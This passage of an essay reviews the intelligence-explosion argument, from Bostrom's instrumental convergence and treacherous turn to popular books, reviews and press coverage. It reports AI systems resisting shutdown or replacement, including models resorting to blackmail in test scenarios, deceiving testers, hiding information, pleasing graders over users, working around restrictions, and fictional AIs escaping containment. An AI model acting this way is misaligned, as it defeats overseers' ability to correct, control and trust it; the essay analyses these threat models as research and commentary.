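Bostrom uses his second thesis, instrumental convergence, to explain why even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might do harm. Some things help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals have reasons to seek them. Bostrom, who credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with pioneering the idea, lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent can do little for its goal once people have switched it off, and it will stop pursuing that goal if they rewrite it.

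Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, from his 2003 paper, combines the two theses. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would have the same reasons to kill people as Turry, the note-writing machine in Urban's essay. Bostrom uses the example to show that a system could kill everyone without malice, a malfunction, or a goal that sounds dangerous. He isn't predicting that anyone will build such a machine. A modest goal might not prevent this outcome either. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check its count repeatedly, if it had no better use for them.

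These are tendencies, and Bostrom gives exceptions to most of them. An agent might change its own goals to win trust, since partners would offer better deals if they could see that it now valued keeping its promises. An agent with reliable advisers has less reason to become cleverer. He also mentions the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. But he sees very few natural limits on the resources an agent could use. Even a superintelligence that cared about only one planet might collect matter from other stars, because it could use the matter to build more computers for planning and to defend the planet.

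Knowing that an agent wants resources is also not enough to predict how it will try to get them. A chess player can be sure that a grandmaster will try to control the centre of the board and still fail to predict the next move.

### Why good behaviour might prove little

Bostrom argues that developers may fail to catch a badly motivated system by watching it while it is still weak. A system that plans ahead may cooperate for as long as people could stop it, and pursue its real goal only once they can't. He calls this the treacherous turn. While the system is weak, more intelligence makes it behave better, so its developers learn to associate intelligence with safety. That association no longer holds once the system is too strong to stop.

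An AI can make this turn without having planned it long in advance. In one of the book's examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, and it gets better at both. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it isn't yet strong enough to get away with this, it may keep the idea to itself. Bostrom also describes an AI that lets its developers shut it down because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals. It malfunctions in an interesting and reassuring way so that they will trust the next system more.

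Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety the better a dangerous system could imitate it. Suppose developers think there is a 20 percent chance that their system is dangerous, and a safe system would always pass their test. A pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2 percent if a dangerous system would pass 10 percent of the time, but only to about 18 percent if it would pass 90 percent of the time.

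Anyone who relies on the treacherous turn therefore has to say when a system becomes able to deceive its testers. If even the weakest systems could do so, no observation of a weak system could count against the danger premise, which would make the premise untestable. Bostrom doesn't need to assume this. A program must be able to keep track of what its testers know to fool them systematically, and researchers can study that ability separately from the program's goals.

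### Which steps need a fast takeoff

| Step | Does it need a fast takeoff? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several paths | No | A slow path still leads to superintelligence. |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Usually | In a slow takeoff, rivals have time to catch up or copy the leader. |
| Orthogonality | No | It concerns which minds are possible, and says nothing about when they appear. |
| Instrumental convergence | No | Any capable planner with a long-term goal has these reasons, although rivals may change the best way to act on them. |
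| Treacherous turn | No, but speed helps | The system must become too strong to stop before people discover its goal. |

The book's most dramatic scenario, in which one machine surpasses its makers and takes over the world, depends on nearly all of these steps. Without a fast takeoff, Bostrom can still make his claims about goals, but he loses most of the reason to expect a single winner. A slower disaster would need another mechanism. Carlsmith's argument allows for one, in which a country gradually hands over its institutions to flawed AI systems.

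Speed also affects how people could respond. Eden quotes Bostrom on the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden plunge in the American stock market. Another automatic system halted trading because somebody had foreseen that events might move too quickly for people to react. Bostrom concluded that developers would have to install safeguards in advance. Such safeguards are most urgent if takeoff is fast.

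### Three objections

Critics often object that a machine clever enough to take over the world would know that the sponsor didn't want electrodes. Bostrom agrees that it would know. But the machine's goal is to make the sponsor happy, and knowing what the sponsor meant doesn't give it a reason to care, just as a tax lawyer can understand what the legislature intended and still use a loophole.

This reply is strong if the makers fix the machine's goal in advance, in words or code. It is weaker if they can train the machine to do what people mean, because its understanding of people then helps it acquire the right goal. The disagreement is then about whether training produces that goal or only behaviour that looks like it.

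Another objection is that goals and intelligence are less separable than Bostrom supposes. An essay in Quillette points out that nothing in a computer program is quite like desire, and argues that valuing things depends on feeling. It reasons that because evaluation is a large part of intelligence, a machine without feelings would struggle to make genuine discoveries, though it concedes that such a machine could in theory exterminate people. Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't mention feelings, and a chess program defends its king without any. The claim about discovery now looks weak, since AI systems prove new theorems whether or not they feel anything.

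A better version of this objection is that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis covers all possible minds, whereas developers will build only the few kinds that their methods produce. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) observes that he defends the thesis by appealing to machines whose final goals are stable and overwhelming, and that he says only that there could be such machines. Few people have a goal like that, and a system trained on human writing might also end up with many loosely held aims that shift with the context. The arguments about protecting a goal at all costs would then apply to it only weakly. The thesis would still be true, but we could learn little from it about the systems people were actually making.

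The third objection is that many AI systems would check one another. In 2012 Bostrom acknowledged that rivals complicate the convergent reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". For example, an agent that starts late may find that others have already claimed everything worth having. If takeoff is slow enough for several projects to stay close in capability, a takeover by one machine looks much less likely.

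AI systems that restrained each other would protect humans only if enough of them had that goal, or if humans kept enough power to be useful allies. European empires checked one another for centuries, and this did very little for the people they colonised. Systems from competing companies may also share a flaw if the companies trained them in similar ways. The objection is strong against Bostrom's case for a single winner but only moderately strong against his fourth premise, danger.

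### The danger premise and real systems

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a critical talk about Bostrom's book, begins with physicists working out in 1945 whether an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust their calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions well. Nobody knows comparable laws for the goals of an AI system, so it is hard to justify a confident forecast of either doom or safety from theory alone, though by 2026 there was some evidence from observation.

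Bostrom wrote before modern language models existed. He thought that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would already have human-level AI or be very close to it. Eden, reviewing the book in April 2026, counts this as a mistake because language models hadn't led to general intelligence. Progress later that year made this verdict less certain.

The order of events matters more for the danger premise. In the book's main scenarios, a machine gets its goal while it still understands people poorly, so its makers have to spell out human values almost from nothing. But language models learned a great deal about human values before anyone gave them much power to act. A developer who wants an honest assistant doesn't have to define honesty in code, because the model has already learned the concept from millions of documents. Bostrom claimed that a machine with human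 values would be harder to make than one whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. That now looks doubtful, at least as a claim about behaviour.

Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch AI researcher, counts the behavior of language models as evidence against Bostrom's book. He argues that they are general AI systems that do what people want, and that they aren't just pretending to be nice until they are strong enough to rebel. Bostrom's idea of a treacherous turn led readers to expect that early cooperation would be a trap. If current models really are cooperative, training has achieved something that Bostrom thought would be very hard.

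Defenders of the danger premise reply that the book was about superintelligence, and that understanding human values isn't the same as being moved by them. The central claims of MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025) are that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals and that these are very likely to be the wrong ones. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build such a system with anything like current methods. These claims go well beyond orthogonality because they concern what training will probably produce. Barnett's evidence bears directly on them, though how much it proves depends on whether methods that work on current models will also work on far more capable ones.

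The AI companies' own reports contain evidence on both sides. In 2025 Anthropic described fictional office scenarios in which AI models learned that they were about to be replaced. Models from Anthropic and several other companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. This looks like instrumental convergence, although the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals. In the same year OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, reported that leading models sometimes hid relevant information during tests. Further training made this much rarer, but the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

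Reports from 2026 went beyond invented scenarios. In July, OpenAI and Apollo found that a model increasingly sided with whatever it believed its grader wanted as training went on, even when users or developers wanted something else. This closely resembles the machine that aims at its sponsor's happiness but misses what the sponsor meant. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal.

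None of these cases amounts to a treacherous turn. The models were mostly trying to finish a task or score well, and the reports don't describe any model that hid a lasting goal of its own while it gathered strength. People also caught the deceptions, which suggests that clumsy deception may appear well before skilled deception and give developers some warning. This is only mildly reassuring, because other deceptions may have gone undetected, and a model that can tell when it is being tested has one of the abilities that a treacherous turn would need.

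The evidence has changed the case for the danger premise without settling it. Teaching a machine what people value has turned out to be far easier than Bostrom expected, but getting a capable system to respect the intended limits every time has not. The companies' reports document failures of roughly the kind he described, on a much smaller scale. No one has yet tested the most important claim, which is about systems that people could no longer correct.

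### Bostrom since 2025

Bostrom thinks events have confirmed his concerns. "It's all happening now," he told the London Standard in an interview that Al-Sibai (2025) reported in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*. He said the world seemed to be on track towards AGI, and that the speed of recent progress had impressed him. Besides aligning AI with human values and governing its use, he wanted people to consider whether some AI systems might themselves have moral status, and whether a superintelligence made on Earth would get along with any that alien civilisations had built. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he told Raskin it would have been better if his worries had proved mistaken, and called the difficulties with alignment "an unfortunate vindication".

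He has nevertheless become an awkward ally for people who want to stop AI development. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers one with risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people now alive have 40 more years on average, and a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise that to 1,400. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch increases average life expectancy when

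(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. With even odds of extinction, the average person could still expect 700 years.

The result comes mostly from the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 percent. The calculation also counts a 50 percent chance of living 1,400 years as equal to a certain 700 years, though many people would choose the certain 700. When Bostrom allows for some aversion to risk, he finds that people should wait somewhat longer, though usually still not for long.

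In Bostrom's models, the best course under a wide range of assumptions is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before putting it into full use, rather than launch as soon as possible. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety researchers would learn fastest during the pause, because they could then experiment on the real system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or into the military, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy.

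Bostrom doesn't withdraw the book's argument for danger in the paper. He treats the probability of catastrophe as an input and considers values as high as 99 percent. But he counts the interests of fewer people. He ended the book by calling the reduction of existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", meaning one that includes all the people who might live in the future. The 2026 calculation counts only people already alive. For them, dying of old age is nearly as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe, but only the catastrophe would prevent every later generation from existing.

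In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he wrote that he had originally planned to analyse the impersonal perspective as well, but had left it for future work "which might never get done". He cautioned that anyone choosing the best timeline all things considered would need to take other important factors into account.

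## The popular books and essays

More people probably came across the intelligence explosion argument in a blog post or a short talk than in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Most of the people who popularised it came from outside AI research, and only Stuart Russell had spent his career in the field. James Barrat makes documentary films, Tim Urban writes an illustrated blog, Raffi Khatchadourian writes for *The New Yorker*, Sam Harris is a neuroscientist and philosopher, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT.

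The popular books and essays drew on the same few ideas. Barrat, Harris and Tegmark all cite Good by name. Barrat also uses Omohundro's account of the drives that almost any goal would give a machine, and Urban relies heavily on Kurzweil's exponential curves and Bostrom's book. Barrat drove to Virginia to interview Good's friends, and in his chapter on the visit he calls Good's best-known paragraph "a simple and elegant proof", although it starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone.

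### Scenes of a sudden explosion

Barrat opens *Our Final Invention* with a story about the Busy Child, an AI running on a supercomputer that is about twice as fast as a human brain. It rewrites its own program every few minutes and becomes 3 percent more intelligent each time. Within two days it is a thousand times as intelligent as any person. Its makers have cut it off from the internet, so it looks for a way out. It might promise them immortality, offer protection from a rival country's AI, or play dead until they reconnect it to find out what went wrong.

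At 3 percent a time, a thousandfold gain takes 234 rewrites, or one every twelve minutes for two days. The percentage and the interval never change, so this is ordinary exponential growth, with a growth exponent of 1. The Busy Child explodes only because Barrat assumes such short rewrites. If each one took three months, about as long as a large training run, the same 234 would take more than fifty-eight years. (Developers now gain far more than 3 percent from a new model, so that isn't a forecast either.)

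Barrat is careless with another set of figures. He writes that microscopic machines that copy themselves every minute and a half would number more than 68 billion after ten hours. Reaching that number takes thirty-six doublings, or only fifty-four minutes at that rate. The total matches a calculation in Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), but that book allows a thousand seconds for each copy.

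*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) begins with a more detailed story. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company, has built an AI called Prometheus. It is worse than people at many things, but it programs AI systems nearly as well as its makers and much faster. The team starts it at nine on a Friday morning, and by ten it has finished version 2.0 of itself. Version 5.0 astonishes them at two in the afternoon, and by nightfall they have version 10.0 earning money on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

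Prometheus resembles Yudkowsky's seed AI more than Good's machine, because it begins with one useful skill and acquires the rest later. New versions appear at a steady rate of roughly one an hour, so if progress accelerates, as the team believes, each version must be a bigger improvement than the last. Tegmark doesn't explain how a system could redesign, train and test itself in an hour.

Tegmark is much more careful about the world outside the computer. The Omegas need three months to build a media company that earns over $100 million a day. Better computer hardware takes up to two years, since human engineers have to understand and build what Prometheus designs. Taking over the world takes longer still, and in the story people do it. The Omegas keep Prometheus offline, run its programs inside simulated computers that allow one file in and one file out, and erase the memory after each job.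 Impett reports in *Prometheus Wired*, a review in *New Left Review*, that Tegmark thinks Prometheus would escape sooner or later.

Tegmark also treats the story as an open question and asks readers whether "something remotely like" it could happen. A later chapter has a section on slow takeoff and worlds with many competing AI systems. He quotes Good's paragraph in full, including the condition about docility.

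### From a survey to ninety minutes

Urban describes the fastest takeoff in any of these works. Ninety minutes after his machine solves the deepest problem in physics, it is 170,000 times as intelligent as a human, which is more than seventeen doublings from human level, or about one every five minutes. The Busy Child takes nearly five hours to double its intelligence once.

Urban's main evidence about takeoff was a survey of experts that Vincent Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013. They defined human-level machines as those that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and superintelligent machines as those that greatly surpassed every human in most professions. Bostrom was cautious about dates, writing in his book that human-level machines had "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century", but might come considerably sooner or much later.

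In the first part of his essay, Urban wrote that many thinkers in the field believed the passage from AGI to superintelligence would probably be very quick, and he described the ninety-minute takeoff as something that could happen. The second part, published on 27 January 2015, included the survey's answers about takeoff and Urban's own, much longer estimate of about twenty years.

The vivid version was easier to share. A week later, Kottke (2015) recommended both parts to his blog's readers in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, quoting the scene and the survey's median date of 2040. He included Urban's warning that this "could happen", but none of the survey's figures for takeoff.

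Readers of the extract alone would not have learned how improbable most experts thought the scene was. The median expert gave superintelligence within two years a 10 percent chance, and a takeoff lasting hours could account for only part of that. Müller and Bostrom had also asked about machines that greatly outperform people at most jobs, which is far short of the extract's 170,000 times human intelligence. And Urban's machine starts with the understanding of a four-year-old, who couldn't do most jobs.

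Muehlhauser made some of these corrections in 2015. He pointed out that belief in a very quick takeoff was a minority position, as Urban's own second part showed. He also thought Urban should have used the answers of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median date for AGI was 2050, because many people in the combined sample weren't AI scientists. He did not consider the ten-year difference between the two groups' median dates large.

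Some of Urban's other errors made progress look faster than it was. He wrote that researchers had just emulated a flatworm's brain, to which Muehlhauser replied, "No we haven't." Urban also wrote that Kurzweil's predictions were 86 percent accurate, but Kurzweil had graded them himself, and independent graders gave him a much lower score. Urban understated how much some people feared superintelligence, however. According to Muehlhauser, many of the people Urban described as merely nervous were 65 to 85 percent confident that it would cause human extinction.

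In the second part of *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Urban (2015) pictures intelligence as a staircase on which people stand a little above chimpanzees. A self-improving machine might need years to climb one step near the chimpanzee's level, but only hours once it was two steps above people. Ten steps above them, it might be climbing four steps a second. The picture helps readers imagine a mind that differs from theirs in quality as well as speed, but it provides no evidence for acceleration, because Urban assumes that the climb gets faster.

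In November 2015, *The New Yorker* published "The Doomsday Invention", Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford announced it on its website as an article about him, the institute and *Superintelligence*. A profile presents an argument as one person's view, so readers are likely to judge Bostrom as well as his premises.

### Harris: no date needed

In the TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, which had about 6.2 million views by May 2024, Harris (2016) argued that people will eventually build superintelligence unless some catastrophe stops them. He assumed that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible. He gave no timeline and said the rate of progress doesn't matter, because "any progress is enough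 to get us ...".

Even if intelligence can go well beyond the human level, as Harris's third assumption holds, continued progress doesn't guarantee that machines will get there. If each gain were half the size of the last, machines could improve forever and never catch up with people. Harris's conclusion is still plausible, because stopping at exactly the human level would be a coincidence, one that Chalmers found hard to believe.

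Harris reasoned that because electronic circuits are about a million times faster than biochemical ones, a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do 20,000 years of their work every week. A project six months ahead of its rivals would then be 500,000 years ahead. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, repeated both figures without questioning them.

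It is a mistake to infer how fast a machine could think from the speed of its circuits alone. Barrat's supercomputer also has very fast circuits, but in total does only about twice as much computing as a brain. If a program needed as much computing as a brain does to think the same thoughts, that machine would do two weeks' thinking in a week. Doing 20,000 years' thinking in a week would take a computer about a million times as powerful as the brain, or a program that needed about a millionth as much computing. Either may be possible one day, but neither follows from the speed of circuits. Much of the research would also have to wait for experiments.

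Harris's argument about timing was stronger. He said that a distant date for superintelligence, such as the fifty or a hundred years critics often gave, wasn't reassuring by itself, because nobody knew how long it would take to learn to build it safely. He borrowed an analogy from Russell, in which aliens send a message that they will arrive in fifty years and people do nothing to prepare. Harris wanted something like a Manhattan Project to prevent an arms race and make AI safe, but admitted that he had no solution.

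### Russell: no explosion needed

Stuart Russell, co-author of one of AI's main textbooks, published *Human Compatible* in October 2019. In getAbstract's interview about the book, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he says that the danger has less to do with power or winning than with "incorrectly or incompletely specified objectives". Designers normally give a machine an objective and leave it to find the best way of achieving it. Russell argues that nobody knows how to write down the whole objective for a machine acting in the real world.

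He compares this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and starved. Midas's power didn't have to grow for this to happen. Likewise, a machine with the wrong objective could do serious harm without becoming more capable, if people had already put it in charge of something important. The mistake doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, though a fast takeoff would leave less time to notice it.

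Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from people's behaviour. In a passage that AI and Faith quotes, he says such a machine would show "a kind of humility", deferring to people and letting them switch it off.

Suppose a machine is considering an action with an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 percent chance of being worth minus 20. If it acts at once, the average gain is 4 (8 minus 4). If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops the action only when it would do harm, the average gain is 8, so the machine does better by not disabling its off switch. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing by letting the owner decide.

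The result also depends on the owner's judgment, which is a weakness. An owner who stopped every harmful action but also blocked six out of ten good ones would reduce the average gain to 3.2, and the machine would then do better to act without permission.

| Work | Year | Arrival of human-level AI | Takeoff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat, *Our Final Invention* | 2013 | Perhaps within the reader's lifetime; some developers hope for little more than a decade | A thousand times human intelligence in two days | Developers' hopes; an invented scenario |
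| Urban, Wait But Why | 2015 | 2040 | Possibly hours; about twenty years by his own estimate | Expert survey; an invented scenario |
| Khatchadourian, "The Doomsday Invention" | 2015 | A profile of Bostrom, not a separate forecast | The same | Bostrom and his book |
| Harris, TED talk | 2016 | Some time, unless a catastrophe stops progress | 20,000 years of human work in a week | Three assumptions; speed of circuits |
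| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | 2017 | No date in the opening story | Ten versions in a day, then years to take over the world | Good's argument; an invented scenario |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2019 | Superintelligence within his children's lifetime, as a loose estimate | The case for danger hardly depends on it | His own judgement; the problem of stating objectives |

### The reviews

Barrat's two-day timeline drew criticism early. Peter (2014), in *Our Final Invention*, a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, called superintelligence within hours the book's weakest claim. He said that many people who had worked on AGI thought it too improbable to deserve much attention, and that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. Peter asked what would follow if an AI took years to become superhuman, or if someone put the chance of a takeover at only 1 percent. He also noted that Barrat's examples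 of advanced societies meeting less advanced ones all involved Europeans and Native Americans, and suggested looking at Japan's contact with the West or the ancient merger that put mitochondria inside our cells.

Scientific American's friendly review of *Our Final Invention* made the more modest argument that Peter had found missing from the book. The reviewer disclosed that he knew Barrat personally and was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. He praised Barrat's clear prose and interviews with researchers, and welcomed the book as an answer to Kurzweil's optimism. But he was less sure than Barrat that AI would transform the world, and noted that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover. He argued that even a small chance of one would justify serious work, since governments already prepare for asteroid impacts, which he thought much less likely. This case for caution is better than the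 one in Barrat's opening story because it would still hold if takeoff took thirty years.

The review mainly criticized Barrat for spending only about half a chapter on what anyone could do. It suggested research on safe designs and measures to stop people from building dangerous ones, perhaps beginning with a ban on high-frequency trading.

Berke, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed Kurzweil, Barrat and Bostrom together for a US Air Force journal. She was sceptical of predicted dates for human-level AI because researchers in the 1970s had also expected it in twenty years. She thought all three authors paid too little attention to earlier technologies whose worst predicted effects never happened. Cooperation, safeguards and technical limits had so far averted the catastrophes people feared from nuclear weapons. She added that the difficulty of building safety into software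 is clear even without a doomsday scenario, since a phone's assistant already has to respond somehow to a suicidal user.

Urban's essay had an easier reception. In *Wait But Why*, published on the Future of Life Institute's website, Guan (2015) called it a "perfect primer for the layperson". Despite his corrections, Muehlhauser generally agreed with the essay and thought it was probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book. Knowledge at Wharton named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the fans of Urban's blog.

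The most hostile response, a 2016 talk by Maciej Cegłowski, the web developer who writes Idle Words, was aimed at the whole genre. He argued that people should doubt the premises about superintelligence, and doubt even more the extreme claims and policies that seemed to follow from them. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) separated the question of whether the central idea was correct from the question of how people were arguing about it. This is useful because an extreme conclusion is a good reason to check the premises more carefully, but it doesn't show which premise is false.

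*Human Compatible* won over some readers who disliked the subject. Gilbey (2019) was impressed by the book, calling it a bold attempt in a *Times Higher Education* review also titled *Human Compatible*. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, found the book clear, often funny, and more down to earth than its rivals, but objected that too many people were writing about superintelligence when existing AI was already causing injustice. She thought Russell's children were much more likely to live through catastrophic warming or a world war than to see superintelligence.

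Dihal gave no figures for that comparison, and it is little help in deciding how many people should work on AI safety, because that also depends on how many already do. She accepted that a few brilliant people should work on it. Her complaint about neglected harms is also weaker against Russell than against Barrat, because machines that pursue badly chosen objectives are a problem at any level of intelligence and cause some of the injustice she had in mind.

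### The sequels of 2025

Two new books that brought the warnings to general readers came out on 16 September 2025, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. One of them, Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion*, has three chapters on the idea in its title. Barrat's summary for Next Big Idea Club, also titled *The Intelligence Explosion*, repeats Good's self-improvement loop and Bostrom's paperclip example. In 2013 Barrat had to invent an AI to frighten readers, but here he starts with products they already use. He describes chatbots that make up academic studies and larger models that gain skills nobody programmed, and he argues that such surprises will get worse as AI approaches the human level.

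In the summary, Barrat was more careful about when AGI would arrive and how fast events would follow, writing that things "could escalate quickly" if developers ever reached it. But he described a larger explosion. The Busy Child was a thousand times as intelligent as a human, while Publishers Weekly, which called *The Intelligence Explosion* a "bleak survey", quotes Barrat on a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent". Kirkus Reviews picked out another of his themes, the fierce competition between technology companies.

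Barrat warned that an AI asked to eliminate cancer might do it by eliminating people, and added that AI had never demonstrated common sense. By 2025 this example had aged badly, because any leading chatbot could have explained what was wrong with that plan. It was harder to know whether a much more capable system would care that the plan would kill people.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, centers on that question. It states the danger premise with more certainty than any of the earlier popular works, but it no longer imagines programmers writing a seed AI whose code they understand. Developers now train enormous networks and can't tell by inspecting them what goals, if any, the training has produced. The book compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. People understand this and still use contraception. An AI might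 likewise know exactly what its makers wanted and pursue something else.

They declined to predict when superintelligence would arrive, and called for an international ban on building it. They argued that superintelligence built with present methods would be fatal however developers reached it, so their argument doesn't require a sudden explosion, though one would bring the danger sooner. This puts them closer to Russell than to Barrat on speed, though not on the remedy. Peter, the blogger who had objected to Barrat's scenario of an explosion within hours, was unpersuaded by this version too, and titled his review "Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence".

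## Public statements, press coverage and their effects

In the spring of 2014, The New York Times and many other American newspapers rejected an article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) traces the article to the first brainstorming meeting held by the founders of the Future of Life Institute, at his house on 15 March. The thirty or so guests broadly agreed that the institute should start by bringing AI safety research into the mainstream, and Wilczek suggested an opinion piece to make the subject harder to ignore. Tegmark recruited Hawking, and also Russell, whom he hadn't yet met. After the rejections, he posted the article on his Huffington Post blog, and Arianna Huffington put it at the top of the site's front page.

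Tegmark credits that front page with a wave of coverage that lasted the rest of the year, but the dates suggest that a reprint did more to cause it. People were already sharing the article in April, when Wei quoted it in *We should take Skynet seriously*, a post on a personal blog. But the alarming headlines came just after 1 May, when The Independent ran the piece with Hawking's photograph and a headline that began with his name. The next day, the Daily Mail ran a headline about AI as possibly "the worst thing to happen to humanity", where the four scientists had written "the best or worst thing". A day later, the news agency UPI distributed Haynes's *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern*, which named the other three authors but credited the warning to Hawking.

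That same month, Haggstrom (2014) noticed that the newspaper had made Hawking look like the leader of the group, and guessed that Tegmark had started the project and written the article. Tegmark's account largely supports this. Hawking's fame brought the argument far more readers, but it also hid that one of the four, Russell, was a leading AI researcher. Critics soon complained that the people warning about AI didn't work on it.

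### Musk, Hawking and Gates

On 2 August 2014, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he spent an hour at MIT talking about space exploration. At the end a student asked about AI, and Musk said in his answer that "we are summoning the demon". Tegmark, who was there, recalls that most of the media reported nothing else. In the same answer, Musk called AI probably the biggest existential threat and suggested that governments might need to oversee it, but that suggestion attracted much less attention.

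Hawking went further in a BBC interview that December, saying AI could "spell the end of the human race". His reason was Good's argument that an AI guiding its own development would redesign itself faster and faster. He stated the self-improvement and acceleration premises in one sentence, without any of the conditions that Good, Chalmers or Bostrom had attached to them.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a calmer warning while answering questions on Reddit in January 2015. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. His concern assumed only steady progress, not an intelligence explosion. He agreed with Musk and said he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

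### A mild letter and its headlines

Because of the headlines about demons, Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute kept reporters away from its first conference, where about seventy researchers met in Puerto Rico on 2 January 2015. The organisers chose the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". On 11 January they published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

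The signatories wrote that AI research was making steady progress and could bring huge benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and attached a list of possible projects. Their most worrying phrase was "potential pitfalls". The letter doesn't mention superintelligence, extinction or the intelligence explosion, and the signatories didn't call for AI research to slow down. They did describe a commercial feedback loop, "a virtuous cycle" in which small improvements are worth large sums and so attract more investment.

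The letter's mild wording could attract people who disagreed about much else. It had just over seventy first signatories, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total has since passed 11,000. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the three founders of DeepMind, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, and Yann LeCun of Facebook, who later became one of the best-known critics of the warnings. Volunteers checked the names by hand to remove pranks such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet".

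Some headlines misrepresented the letter. CNET called its story *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. Gorey (2015), in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity*, added a picture of the Terminator and wrote that the institute was promoting more regulation, which the letter doesn't mention. BBC News summarized the letter fairly accurately, but its headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was false because the signatories had recommended more research and pledged no restraint. The BBC filled out its story with Hawking's remarks from December. Other reports were more careful, including the news agency AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015).

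Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused the press of lying. Its writer pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who worked on the letter they were covering, and both had relied on Musk and Hawking, who weren't AI researchers. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that one of its purposes was to calm fears of AI. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us" and that he worried more about a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data.

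The magazine had to add a correction almost immediately. On 15 January Musk announced that he was giving $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The magazine's writer admitted underplaying the institute's interest in superintelligence. Reporters had misdescribed the letter but had been more accurate about the people behind it. Eight months earlier, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark had all signed an article which said that AI might be the last event in human history. The institute had written a letter that almost any AI researcher could sign, and the public's understanding of it then depended on which signatories reporters chose to quote.

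Selman also doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and thought there might be fundamental barriers. By 2026 AI systems wrote most of the leading companies' code and had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. His reassurance about the letter was accurate, but it rested on a forecast that was much too cautious.

### Thirty years of one newspaper

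In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) tried to measure how much of the coverage was alarming, which striking headlines can't show. They collected every article The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in all, and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph and rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also ticked any specific hopes or fears it contained, such as better healthcare or losing control of AI.

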